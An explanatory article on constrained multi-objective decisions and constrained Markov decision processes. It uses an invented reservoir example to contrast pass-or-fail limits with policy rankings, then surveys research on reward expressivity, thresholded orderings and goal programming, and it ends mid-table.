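# Checking a policy against limits and ranking policies against each other in constrained multi-objective decisions

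## Policies, objectives, limits and the two questions

In a constrained multi-objective decision, the decision-maker cares about several quantities and has set limits on some of them in advance. For example, a water authority wants revenue from its dam but will not accept more than a certain risk of flooding. A network operator wants to carry as much traffic as possible while keeping delays short. These problems arise in operations research, engineering control, finance, environmental regulation and ethics.

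Anyone who sets limits of this kind can ask whether a given option respects them and which of two options is better. Answering the first question gives a list of the options that pass, but ranking them by merit takes further assumptions, which are easy to overlook.

### The reservoir

Reservoir management is a common example. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes an operator who controls the gates at the outlet of a lake. Farmers downstream need water in the irrigation season, so the operator stores it through winter and spring, but a fuller lake floods more easily. People on the shore want the level to stay within a certain range, and hydropower adds another interest. Because these interests conflict, no way of operating the gates is best for everyone.

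A *policy* is a complete rule saying what to do in each situation. A crude example is "open the gates fully whenever the lake is above the spring mark, and by a third otherwise". A single instruction such as "open the gates today" is an action. An *objective* is a quantity used to score policies. The operator in the example below has three objectives: annual revenue, the probability of at least one flood in a year, and the expected number of shortage days (days when farmers get less water than they need).

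A *limit*, also called a constraint or threshold, is a fixed bound on a policy's score on an objective. This operator's two limits are a maximum annual flood probability of 1% and a maximum of 10 expected shortage days. A policy *passes* (is feasible) if it meets every limit and *fails* (is infeasible) otherwise. An *acceptability test* is a rule that classifies each policy on its own as passing or failing.

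The operator has five policies to choose from. The numbers are invented, and revenue is in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Revenue | Annual flood probability | Expected shortage days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.8% | 9 | passes |
| B | 90 | 0.2% | 4 | passes |
| C | 130 | 1.5% | 9 | fails |
| D | 140 | 0.9% | 30 | fails |
| E | 85 | 1.2% | 12 | fails |
| *Limit* | none | at most 1% | at most 10 | |

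C breaks the flood limit, D breaks the shortage limit, and E breaks both by a little. A policy's *violation* is the amount by which it exceeds a limit, and its *relative violation* is that amount divided by the limit. C's violation is 0.5 percentage points, or 0.5 in relative terms. D's is 20 days, or 2 in relative terms. Dividing by the limit puts percentage points and days on the same scale, but a relative violation of 0.5 is not necessarily as bad for floods as it is for shortages.

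### Markov decision processes, with and without limits

The usual model of where the scores in the table come from is the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of a decision that someone makes repeatedly as circumstances change. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the reservoir, the state would be the lake level and the date, the action would be a gate setting, and the probabilities would reflect the weather. "Markov" means that the current state already contains all the past information relevant to what comes next.

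The value of a policy π is the total reward it brings on average:

V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and the expectation E is taken over the starting state, the weather and any random choices the policy makes. Over a fixed period such as a year, modellers typically add up the rewards without discounting them, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*.

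With several objectives there are several reward functions, and each policy has a value on every one of them. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) picks out one objective to maximise and sets limits on the rest. In the form that Gladin and colleagues use, the problem is to

maximise V₀(π) over all policies π, subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

V₀ is the expected total on the main objective, V₁ to V_m are the expected totals on the others, and the cᵢ are fixed numbers. The limits are floors, so for anything the decision-maker wants less of, one flips the sign. In the reservoir example V₀ is revenue, V₁ is minus the flood probability with c₁ = −1%, and V₂ is minus the number of shortage days with c₂ = −10. A probability fits this scheme because it too is an expected total. If the modeller charges 1 for the first flood of the year and nothing for later ones, the expected charge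 equals the chance of a flood that year. (The state then has to record whether a flood has already happened.)

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the opposite convention, in which costs must stay at or below their bounds. It writes Π_C for the feasible set, which contains the policies that meet those bounds. Solving the CMDP means finding the policy in that set with the highest main score.

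*Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) maximises a long-run average reward under a "hard limit" on average cost, with computer and communication networks in mind. The basic reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

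Of the five reservoir policies, the constrained maximum is A, which meets the limits and earns more than B. The formula identifies only the maximum and does not rank the other four.

### Ranking, partial ranking and dominance

A *ranking*, or total preorder, is a relation that compares any two policies, allows ties and is transitive, meaning that if one policy is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Revenue alone ranks the five policies D, C, A, B, E, from highest to lowest. Any single objective gives a ranking, because two values are either equal or one is larger. However, Roijers and colleagues note that even a single objective ranks policies completely only once the starting state, or the probability of each starting state, is fixed. Otherwise, one policy may do better than another when the lake starts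 full and worse when it starts low.

Several objectives together give less. One policy can be ahead on revenue and behind on floods, and then the scores alone do not order the pair. What remains is a *partial ranking*, a transitive relation that leaves some pairs uncompared. The most familiar is *Pareto dominance*. A policy π dominates another policy π′ when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

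Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for at least one i.

A and B each dominate E, since they earn more, flood less often and leave the farmers short on fewer days. Dominance ranks only these two of the ten pairs. A earns 10 more than B, but B floods a quarter as often as A. C and A have the same number of shortage days, but C earns more and floods more often.

Researchers call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. The set of all such policies gives the Pareto front, a term used in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) and many other works. If the five policies were the only ones available, A, B, C and D would all be on the front, even though two of them violate limits. Dominance takes no account of limits, so a Pareto optimal policy can still be unacceptable.

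Turning a partial ranking into a full one requires more information. Hayes and colleagues note that a utility function, which converts all of a policy's scores into one number, would be enough. They also warn against letting engineers choose that function, because the engineers would be guessing at trade-offs that the actual decision-makers should make. For the reservoir, the decision-maker might be a government.

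### Mixes

A *mix* is a policy that picks one of several other policies at random at the start, with stated probabilities, and follows it throughout. For example, the operator might toss a fair coin on 1 January and follow B all year on heads and C all year on tails. The expected score of a mix is the weighted average of the scores of its parts. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) states this property for decision problems in which the state is partly hidden. The half-and-half mix of B and C therefore has a revenue of 110, a flood probability of 0.85% and 6.5 shortage days. It passes and earns more than A, even though C fails.

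In about half of all years, then, the operator would run a policy that breaks the flood limit when judged alone. An algorithm in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) similarly draws one of two policies at the start of each episode. The drawn policy may fall below the required threshold, because the guarantee covers only the average over the draw. A CMDP also applies its limits to the mix as a whole, so requiring each year's policy to meet them would take a different constraint.

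*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) draws a policy once, at the first step, whereas Beutler and Ross toss a coin in every period. Earlier tosses give an observer no clue to later ones, but after a single draw, an observer who watches the gates in January may be able to tell which policy is running and so predict what the operator will do in June.

The best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right. In the left state, staying earns nothing, and moving right earns +1 on the main objective and −1 on the limited one. In the right state, the only action earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the score on the limited objective must be at least 0.

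Suppose the system starts on the left with probability 3/4. Always staying there meets the limit and scores 0.25 on the main objective. Always moving scores 1 but breaks the limit, because it brings the limited objective to −0.5. Moving with probability 1/3 brings the limited objective to 0, which meets the limit, and scores 0.5 on the main objective. That is twice the best score that a policy can reach within the limit without randomising.

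### The two questions

The question "Does this policy pass?" concerns only one policy and the fixed limits. To answer it for A, the operator compares 0.8% with 1% and 9 days with 10. The answer would be the same if B, C, D and E did not exist.

Answering "Which of these two is better?" requires a relation between policies. Someone has to decide how much revenue makes up for how much flooding, or find a rule that avoids the trade. The limits do not settle this, because they were chosen to mark where policies become unacceptable. A person could agree to both limits without having any view on whether A is better than B.

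A further question is whether any policy passes at all. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls this the feasibility problem and distinguishes it from finding the best policy. It can be much harder than checking a single policy. In a known, finite model, checking one policy means computing its scores and comparing them with the limits. Deciding whether some policy passes, when policies may not randomise, is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

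Some researchers report answers to both questions side by side. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and reward, on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. They called a policy safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. For each method, they reported the share of tasks on which it was safe and the number on which it earned the highest reward of all the safe methods. These two measures rank the methods differently. PPOLag was safe in 96% of cases on average but earned the highest safe reward in only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, while P3O was safe in 71% and earned the highest safe reward in 8.

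The wins column compares only policies that pass. Methods with costs of 26 and 400 would both count as unsafe, and neither column would distinguish between them. This is acceptable in a benchmark meant to find good safe methods, but it leaves the unsafe ones unranked.

A full ranking has to order them. For the reservoir it must settle ten pairs, and they fall into three groups:

- pass with pass: A and B;
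- fail with fail: C and D, C and E, D and E;
- pass with fail: A and B, each against C, D and E.

In the first two groups, both policies get the same result on the acceptability test, so ranking them requires another criterion. In the last group, the results differ. Roijers and colleagues rank any policy that fails below any policy that passes, however well either does on the other objectives. This is a convention, and others are in use. C leaves the farmers short on as many days as A and earns 30 more, but adds 0.7 percentage points of flood risk. An operator who applied a penalty proportional to the violation could rank C above A.

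## What a pass-or-fail test says and what it leaves undecided

### Two classes and no more

Under the operator's test, A and B pass and C, D and E fail. The five policies have 5! = 120 strict orders from best to worst, and the test alone rules out none of them. If the operator also adopts the convention that every passing policy ranks above every failing one, 12 orders remain, because A and B can fill the top two places in 2 ways and C, D and E can fill the bottom three in 6. "A, B, C, D, E" and "B, A, E, D, C" are two of the twelve.

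Pareto dominance does not shorten the list, because it ranks only A and B above E, and all twelve orders already do that.

The number of remaining orders depends on the limits. If k of the five policies pass, k! × (5 − k)! orders remain. That is 12 when two or three pass, 24 when one or four pass, and all 120 when every policy passes or every policy fails. An authority that cut the flood limit to 0.1% would reject all five policies and learn nothing about their order. Adding progressively stricter tests would split the classes, but two policies with the same results on every test would stay in the same class.

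Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a set of acceptable policies as a preference with only two equivalence classes, the good and the bad. On that reading, A and B tie, although the operator has never compared them.

A ranking also doesn't show which policies are acceptable. If someone knows only that the order is A, B, C, D, E, the line between acceptable and unacceptable could go in any of six places: above A, below E, or in one of the four gaps. If repairs to the gates make A and B impossible to carry out, C moves to the top of the list, but the order alone wouldn't show that C floods too often.

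Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a set of acceptable policies as the result of cutting a ranking of policies at a chosen value and discarding the order within each part. They conclude that a ranking contains strictly more information than a set. This is true only if the cutoff is also known. Without the cutoff, the ranking doesn't show which policies are acceptable, though it still contains the order that the set discards.

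### Choosing, sorting and ranking

Roy (1976), in *A conceptual framework for a normative theory of "decision-aid"*, distinguishes three things a decision-maker may want from an analyst. One is the choice of a single best option, which is what people usually mean by optimisation. Roy objects to treating this as the only natural way to pose a problem.

Another approach is to sort the options into three classes. The analyst accepts those that are good enough, rejects those that are far too bad, and sends the rest for further examination. Roy's examples include diplomas, bank credit and entry to a school. In principle everyone could pass. The middle class matters because, as Roy notes, the line between acceptable and unacceptable is often fuzzy. A factory's maximum output, for example, may not be a hard limit, because the manager could use overtime or subcontractors. A dam regulator using three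 classes might put both A and E in the middle one, since both are close to the limits and the estimates of flood risk are uncertain.

The last is to rank the options, which Roy recommends when they compete and the decision-maker knows in advance that not all the good ones can go ahead. Examples are research projects in a firm or candidates for several similar posts. The analyst groups the options into small classes and puts the classes in order. The decision-maker then draws the line between acceptance and rejection by judgement or negotiation, and where it falls may depend on the budget. In sorting, by contrast, the standard is set before the options are assessed.

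All three could arise at one reservoir with five candidate operating rules. A regulator who licenses rules has to sort them, and an operator who must run one next year has to choose. A ministry that can pay for detailed studies of only two has to rank the five at least far enough to find the top two.

People can also choose using a test alone. The economist Herbert Simon described this in the 1950s and called it satisficing. The chooser sets a level that counts as good enough, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. An operator who satisficed with the two reservoir limits would take whichever of A and B came up first. If the options came up in random order, each would be chosen half the time, and two operators with identical limits could choose different policies without either making a mistake. If no option reaches the level, the chooser must either search further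 or lower it. In Simon's account, the level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

### Acceptable sets and a single reward

An authority could also state its test by listing the acceptable policies one by one. Some lists are equivalent to limits on expected totals and others are not. Research on this question began with a single reward function. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants from a learning program, Bob, and has to convey it through rewards. The rewards must be Markov, which means that they depend only on the current step and not on anything earlier. Alice may have in mind any of three things:

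- a set of acceptable policies, all of them deterministic (a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state);
- a partial ordering of policies, in which she might single out some as great, some as good and some as bad, and have no opinion on the rest;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are particular histories of states and actions.

For sets of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues define two versions of success. In the "equal" version, all acceptable policies tie for the highest value and every other policy scores less. In the "range" version, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one. The range version is equivalent to a single limit, because Alice can place a bound between the lowest acceptable value and the highest unacceptable one.

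A two-state example separates the versions. Suppose a simplified reservoir alternates between winter and summer, and in each season the operator makes either a small release of water or a large one. There are four deterministic policies: SS, SL, LS and LL, where the first letter gives the winter release and the second the summer release. Because the seasons alternate whatever the operator does, a policy's value is a winter part plus a summer part, and therefore

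V(SS) + V(LL) = V(SL) + V(LS).

Suppose Alice accepts every policy except LL. A reward of 1 for each small release and 0 for each large one gives LL a value of 0 and every other policy a higher value, so the range version works. The equal version cannot work, because if SS, SL and LS all have the same value, the equation gives LL that value too.

Now suppose she accepts only SL and LS, perhaps because two small releases a year leave the lake too full and two large ones leave it too empty. If SL and LS each beat both SS and LL, the right side of the equation would be larger than the left, which is impossible. So both versions fail, and no single limit on an expected total can separate SL and LS from SS and LL.

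Abel and colleagues also give the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid of squares. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward puts these four above all the others. According to the paper's appendix, if a policy is not already the best from every square, changing its move at some single square gives a policy that does at least as well. But under a reward that put the four on top, a policy that goes up everywhere except at one square would do strictly worse than "always up", because it is not one of the four. So "always up" would already have to be the best from every square, and so would the other three. All four moves would then be equally good at every square, and a policy that moves at random would do just as well as the four acceptable ones.

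To see how common such failures are, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They used a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, to check whether each set had a suitable reward. In nearly all their settings, some sets had none. The range version succeeded more often than the equal version. Suitable rewards became rarer as the policies in a set became less alike. This fits the grid example, where the acceptable policies differ at every square.

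The original theorem is that some environments have an acceptable set that no Markov reward can express. In their 2026 restatement, Abel and Ho write that every finite environment has such a set, which is too strong. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any acceptable set.

### Policies as points and limits as cuts

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) lets Alice use several rewards, each with its own lower limit. This setup has the constraints of a CMDP but no objective to maximise. Miura treats the question as a geometric one.

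Start by turning each policy into a point. For every state s and action a, compute the expected number of times that the policy takes that action in that state, with later times counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

The list of these numbers is the policy's *occupancy measure*. For the two-season reservoir with γ = 0.9 and a start in winter, the weighted number of winters is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26. The weighted number of summers is 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74, so the two add up to 10.

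| Policy | Small, winter | Large, winter | Small, summer | Large, summer | All large releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| SL | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| LS | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 5.26 |
| LL | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 10 |

The value V of a policy under any reward r is then the sum of r(s, a) × ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in ρ, so a limit such as V ≥ c makes a flat cut through the space of points, and the policies on one side of the cut meet the limit. With several limits, the passing policies are those on the right side of every cut.

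Miura's example has two rewards. The first gives +1 for each use of the second action (here, a large release), and the other gives −1. The limits are 2 and −8, so the weighted number of large releases must be at least 2 and at most 8. SL and LS pass with 4.74 and 5.26, while SS and LL fail with 0 and 10. The two limits therefore accept only SL and LS, which one reward could not do. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the dimension of the space in which the points lie as |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Here that is 2, so the points fit in a plane. The four policies are the corners of a rectangle, with SL and LS at opposite corners, so separating them from SS and LL takes two straight lines, which can be parallel.

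The *convex hull* of a set of points consists of the points themselves and all their weighted averages. Miura proves the general result that some collection of limits separates the good policies from the bad ones exactly when no bad policy's point lies in the convex hull of the good policies' points.

If a bad point is a weighted average of good points, its value under each reward is the same weighted average of theirs. The good points' values are all at or above the limit, so the bad policy's value is too, and it passes. If a bad point lies outside the hull of the good points, a flat cut separates it from all of them. One such cut for each bad policy excludes them all, so the number of limits never needs to exceed the number of bad policies. A single limit is enough only if the hull of the good points and the hull of the bad points do not meet. In the two-season example they do meet, because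 the midpoint between SL and LS is also the midpoint between SS and LL.

Limits can mark off any set of deterministic policies, because the policies' points are corners of the set of all possible points, and a corner is never an average of other points. The exception is when two policies differ only in states they never reach. They then share the same point, and no limit can separate them. In the grid example, if moves always succeed and the start is fixed, "always up" has the same point as a policy that goes up from the start but would go left on squares it never visits, so limits cannot accept the first and reject the second. If moves sometimes slip, so that every square is within reach, Miura's result implies that limits can mark off the four one-way policies.

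However, limits of this kind may look nothing like a limit on floods or shortages. The proof constructs a reward specifically for each rejected policy, and there may be very many rejected policies. A model with ten lake levels, twelve months and three gate settings has 3¹²⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁵⁷. The theorem shows that a suitable collection of limits exists, but not that anyone could write it down or explain it to the farmers.

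An authority might accept policies A and B but refuse a randomised policy that tosses a coin between them. Limits on expected totals cannot express this, because the randomised policy's expected totals lie between those of A and B, so it meets every limit that both meet. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the occupancy measures meeting every safety limit form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents or holes, because each limit adds a linear inequality. The scores that passing policies can achieve also form a convex polytope.

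A mix of two failing policies, however, may pass. In the two-season example, suppose the operator tosses a coin once and then follows SS for ever on heads and LL for ever on tails. The expected weighted number of large releases is 5, which is within both limits, although SS and LL both fail. This mix has the same occupancy measure as a single coin toss between SL and LS, and as a policy that tosses a new coin every season. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows how to find such a season-by-season policy for any given policy. In each state, the new policy takes each action with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ over all actions in that state. People downstream would notice a large difference between years of only large releases and a regular alternation, but no limit on expected totals of step-by-step rewards can distinguish the coin toss between SS and LL from the one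 between SL and LS.

### Checking one policy and finding one that passes

Computing one policy's scores means solving a system of linear equations for each objective, and the work grows moderately with the size of the model. Finding out whether any deterministic policy passes is NP-hard. The number of policies alone does not explain this, because an MDP with one objective and no limits has just as many, and fast methods find the best one.

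The proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* relies on a famous hard problem. Given a map of towns and one-way roads, is there a round trip that visits every town exactly once? Mathematicians call such a trip a Hamiltonian cycle. The proof turns the map into a decision problem in which the towns are the states and the roads out of a town are the actions there. The traveller earns 1 on each departure from the home town and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of 1/2. A deterministic policy that brings the traveller home every m steps is worth

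1 + (1/2)ᵐ + (1/2)²ᵐ + … = 1 / (1 − (1/2)ᵐ).

With four towns, a loop of two steps is worth 4/3, a loop of three 8/7 and a loop of four 16/15. A policy that never returns home is worth 1. If two limits require the value to be at least 16/15 and at most 16/15, a deterministic policy passes only if the traveller first gets home after exactly four steps. The traveller cannot visit any other town twice on the way, because a deterministic policy would then repeat the same detour for ever, so the trip must go through all four towns. Some deterministic policy therefore passes exactly when the map has a round trip that visits every town once, and a fast method for finding passing policies would also solve the old problem of finding such a trip.

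The same example shows why randomising makes the question easier. Suppose the map has a three-step loop through the home town and a route that never returns. A traveller who takes the loop with probability 7/15 and the other route with probability 8/15 has an expected value of 7/15 × 8/7 + 8/15 × 1 = 16/15. This mix meets both limits even if no round trip exists. If randomised policies are allowed, linear programming can efficiently determine whether the convex polytope of solutions contains any point. This depends on all the objectives using the same discount factor. The blog post cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that with many limits, each with a different discount factor, the problem is NP-hard again.

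Some practical reasons to insist on deterministic policies remain despite the extra work. The post gives the example of a website that rolls dice to decide what each customer sees, which makes it hard to explain a decision or hold anyone accountable for it. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) mentions a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

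The difficulty of finding a passing policy also depends on the number and type of limits. With a single limit on an expected total, it is easy to find the policy that does best on the limited objective alone and check whether it passes. McMahan notes that the search becomes NP-hard with two such limits, and that one chance constraint can be enough to make it so. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that the feasibility problem for deterministic policies is hard over both finite and infinite horizons. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) considers only policies that have the highest possible chance of reaching a target. It shows that checking whether a given deterministic policy of this kind keeps its cost below a bound takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any such policy does is NP-complete.

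McMahan also shows that, with one limit on an expected total, an algorithm can find a deterministic policy that meets the limit and comes as close as desired to the best achievable value. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for nearly 25 years. McMahan points out that no such approximation is possible in general for chance constraints or for several limits at once.

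If a ranking puts every passing policy above every failing one, finding its top policy is at least as hard as the feasibility problem, because checking whether that policy passes shows whether any policy does. Comparing two given policies can still be easy, as long as the comparison rule uses only their scores and the limits.

### The case for specifying a whole ranking

If the only aim were to say which policy is best, rewards would be more than adequate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that for any deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal. For instance, the reward could be 1 for each step that follows the policy and 0 for each step that departs from it. They consider this notion of a task too weak and prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies. (They also prove that a single reward can reproduce an ordering built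 from several rewards only if it amounts to a weighted sum of them.)

Their reason is that training rarely reaches the optimum. In a robotics problem, no one expects the learning algorithm to find the best possible policy. It will produce an imperfect one, and which one depends on how the reward orders the imperfect policies. Subramani and colleagues give the same reason for comparing 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy orderings that each can express. They add that orderings are the finest unit of comparison they know of, and that which orderings a utility function can represent is also a question in classical decision theory.

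The paper by Abel and colleagues includes a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. The task is usually described as reaching the goal as quickly as possible, which identifies the best policy but does not distinguish between walking straight into the fire and standing still for ever. A set of acceptable policies that excludes both does not distinguish between them either. Suppose a program learning to run the reservoir received 1 for a policy that passes and 0 for one that fails. It would receive 0 both for E, which is slightly over both limits, and for D, which leaves the farmers short on 30 days a year, so the reward would not steer it towards the limits.

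A set of acceptable policies can be enough when the learner can reach the optimum. On the same grid, Abel and colleagues computed a reward from a set of two acceptable policies, both very cautious near the fire, and trained a standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, on it. Averaged over 50 runs, the algorithm quickly reached one of the two policies. The ordinary goal-and-fire reward led to policies that did not quite match either. But this grid has only twelve squares, and the argument for full orderings concerns problems too large for the learner to solve exactly.

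A full ranking also requires much more from the person who supplies it. Alice can name a few acceptable policies without having a view on how millions of bad ones compare, and many of those comparisons will never matter. Subramani and colleagues found no specification method that is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques, and they suspect that the most expressive methods are intractable in general. An operator who picks once from a short list only needs to identify the best passing policy or, if none passes, the least bad one.

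## Ranking policies that all pass

A and B both meet the reservoir operator's limits. A earns 100 units of revenue and B earns 90, but A has a flood probability of 0.8% and 9 shortage days, while B has 0.2% and 4 days. A policy's *margin* on a limit is how far inside that limit it is. A's margins are 0.2 percentage points and 1 day, and B's are 0.8 percentage points and 6 days. To rank the two policies, the operator has to decide whether B's extra margin is worth anything and, if so, whether it is worth 10 units of revenue.

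The CMDP rule ranks A first because it gives no value to margin. A and B tie for an operator who satisfices, and neither policy Pareto-dominates the other.

### Maximising one objective

Among policies that pass, the CMDP rule compares only the main score:

π is at least as good as π′ when V₀(π) ≥ V₀(π′).

A would still win if it earned 90.01. If it earned exactly 90, the two would tie, even though B would then dominate A. So the solution of a CMDP can be a dominated policy, but only when several policies share the highest main score, because any policy that dominates the solution also meets the limits and does at least as well on the main objective. The operator can avoid this without losing revenue by breaking revenue ties in favour of the larger total margin. This doesn't help B in the actual example, where B earns less than A.

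A method can put safety first and still choose a policy that uses up the whole safety margin. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains control programs on recorded data in two stages. The first minimises expected cost, where cost measures unsafe behaviour. The second maximises reward among policies whose expected cost stays within a fixed budget. The first stage would rank B above A, but the second would reverse that order. If the second stage had to keep the lowest expected cost found in the first, B would win, because strict priority for flood risk ranks 0.2% ahead of 0.8% whatever the revenue.

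### Capping scores at the limit

Strict priority uses the second objective only when two policies tie on the first, and exact ties are rare. Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, create ties by capping the first score at a critical level. Their example is a hungry donkey standing midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other. The donkey can't bear to lose either, so it stays in the middle and starves. The paper proposes comparing the donkey's policies first on the amount eaten, ignoring anything above what it needs to survive, and then on the number of plates stolen. All the policies that keep the donkey alive tie on food, and the one with the fewest thefts ranks highest.

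This is *thresholded lexicographic ordering*. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define it for any number of objectives. The user puts the objectives in order of importance and gives each one except the last a threshold τᵢ. The method replaces each score Vᵢ by

min(Vᵢ, τᵢ)

and compares these capped scores in order of importance. The first difference decides. If there is none, the last objective decides, without a cap.

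Suppose the operator ranks floods first, then shortages, then revenue. With the signs flipped so that more is better, A's capped flood score is min(−0.8, −1) = −1 and B's is min(−0.2, −1) = −1. Both capped shortage scores are −10. The policies tie on both constraints, so the ranking depends on revenue, and A wins. Any two passing policies are ranked as they would be under the CMDP rule, whether floods or shortages come first. Tercan and Prabhu observe that once some policy can satisfy all the constraints, the constraints' order of importance no longer affects which policy is best.

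*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) applies the same idea to a car merging onto a highway, with rules about collisions, hard braking by the car behind, headway and comfort. Each rule has a risk measure q and a threshold γ, and the paper compares policies on the excess, max(q − γ, 0). Policies with risks at or below the threshold are "equally acceptable" on that rule. If every objective has a threshold, policies that meet them all tie, as they do under satisficing. A and B would tie in this way with a revenue threshold of 80.

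The choice between A and B also depends heavily on the exact limit. With a flood limit of 0.8%, A wins, but with a limit of 0.79%, A fails and B wins. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) presents a version that filters a program's actions this way and concedes that the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary".

Some methods use a *slack* instead, which is a permitted distance from the best achievable score. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes", which is a threshold, with "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could", which is a slack. If the operator allowed a slack of 0.3 percentage points on flood risk, the limit would be 0.5%, because B's risk is 0.2%, and A would be excluded. If B could no longer be carried out, A would have the lowest flood risk of the remaining four and would become acceptable. Whether a policy passes under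 a slack depends on the other options, unlike under a fixed limit.

### Learning under a cap

The ordering is well defined, but programs that learn by trial and reward have trouble with it. Q-learning estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each action in each state if the program acts optimally afterwards. Thresholded Q-learning rules out actions whose estimate on the first objective is below the threshold and uses the second objective to choose among the rest.

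Tercan and Prabhu show how this fails in a small maze. The first objective is to reach a goal two squares away, and the second is to avoid a penalty square on the way. A detour around the penalty square takes four steps. If the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the first step of the direct route is worth 0.9 and the first step of the detour is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. With a threshold above 0.729, the program rejects the detour and walks through the penalty square. With a threshold of 0.729, it accepts the detour. But on the last square before the goal, moving into the goal is worth 1, and bumping into the wall is worth 0.9, because the program could still enter the goal on the next step. Both actions pass the threshold and avoid the penalty, so the program may keep bumping into the wall forever.

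The threshold was meant for the whole journey, but the program applies it afresh on every square. Gabor and colleagues' method has a related weakness, because it caps the score at every stage and not only at the end. Suppose the donkey needs 10 units of food and a policy gives it 12 or 8 with equal probability. The average is 10, so the policy meets the requirement. If the method caps the 12 at 10 before averaging, the result is 9, and the policy appears to fail. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation may lose the best solutions to the original problem.

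Tercan and Prabhu try several repairs. One estimates the first objective by assuming that the program's next action will be the one that is best for the second objective. This stops the estimates from including a step into the goal that the program never takes, but they can then oscillate around the threshold. Another expands the description of the state to include how much of the allowance has been used, so that the program's choices can depend on how much is left.

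Their main proposal adjusts the policy directly. At each update, it improves the most important objective still below its threshold, in a direction chosen to avoid harming any objective ranked above it. In two mazes of the kinds that defeat thresholded Q-learning, 7 of 10 training runs in one and 4 of 10 in the other produced policies that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In one variant, the program may give up some of a score's margin above its threshold to improve another objective. *LPPG-RL* (2025) also adjusts policies directly, using projections to respect an order of priority among objectives and constraints.

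### Goal programming

Goal programming sets a target on every objective, including revenue, and looks for the policy that comes closest to all of them. Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, writes the shortfall and the surplus of a score yᵢ relative to its target bᵢ as

nᵢ = max(bᵢ − yᵢ, 0) and pᵢ = max(yᵢ − bᵢ, 0).

One version minimises the weighted sum of the shortfalls, Σ wᵢnᵢ. Another, which Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988) describe in *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support*, minimises the distance from the target, so it counts surpluses as well. Its simplest form minimises Σ wᵢ(nᵢ + pᵢ).

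Suppose the operator's targets are a revenue of 80, a flood probability of 1% and 10 shortage days. A sixth policy, F, earns 84, with a flood probability of 0.9% and 9.5 shortage days. F passes, but A and B both dominate it. The table divides each surplus by its target to put the three objectives on the same scale.

| Policy | Revenue surplus | Flood surplus | Shortage surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
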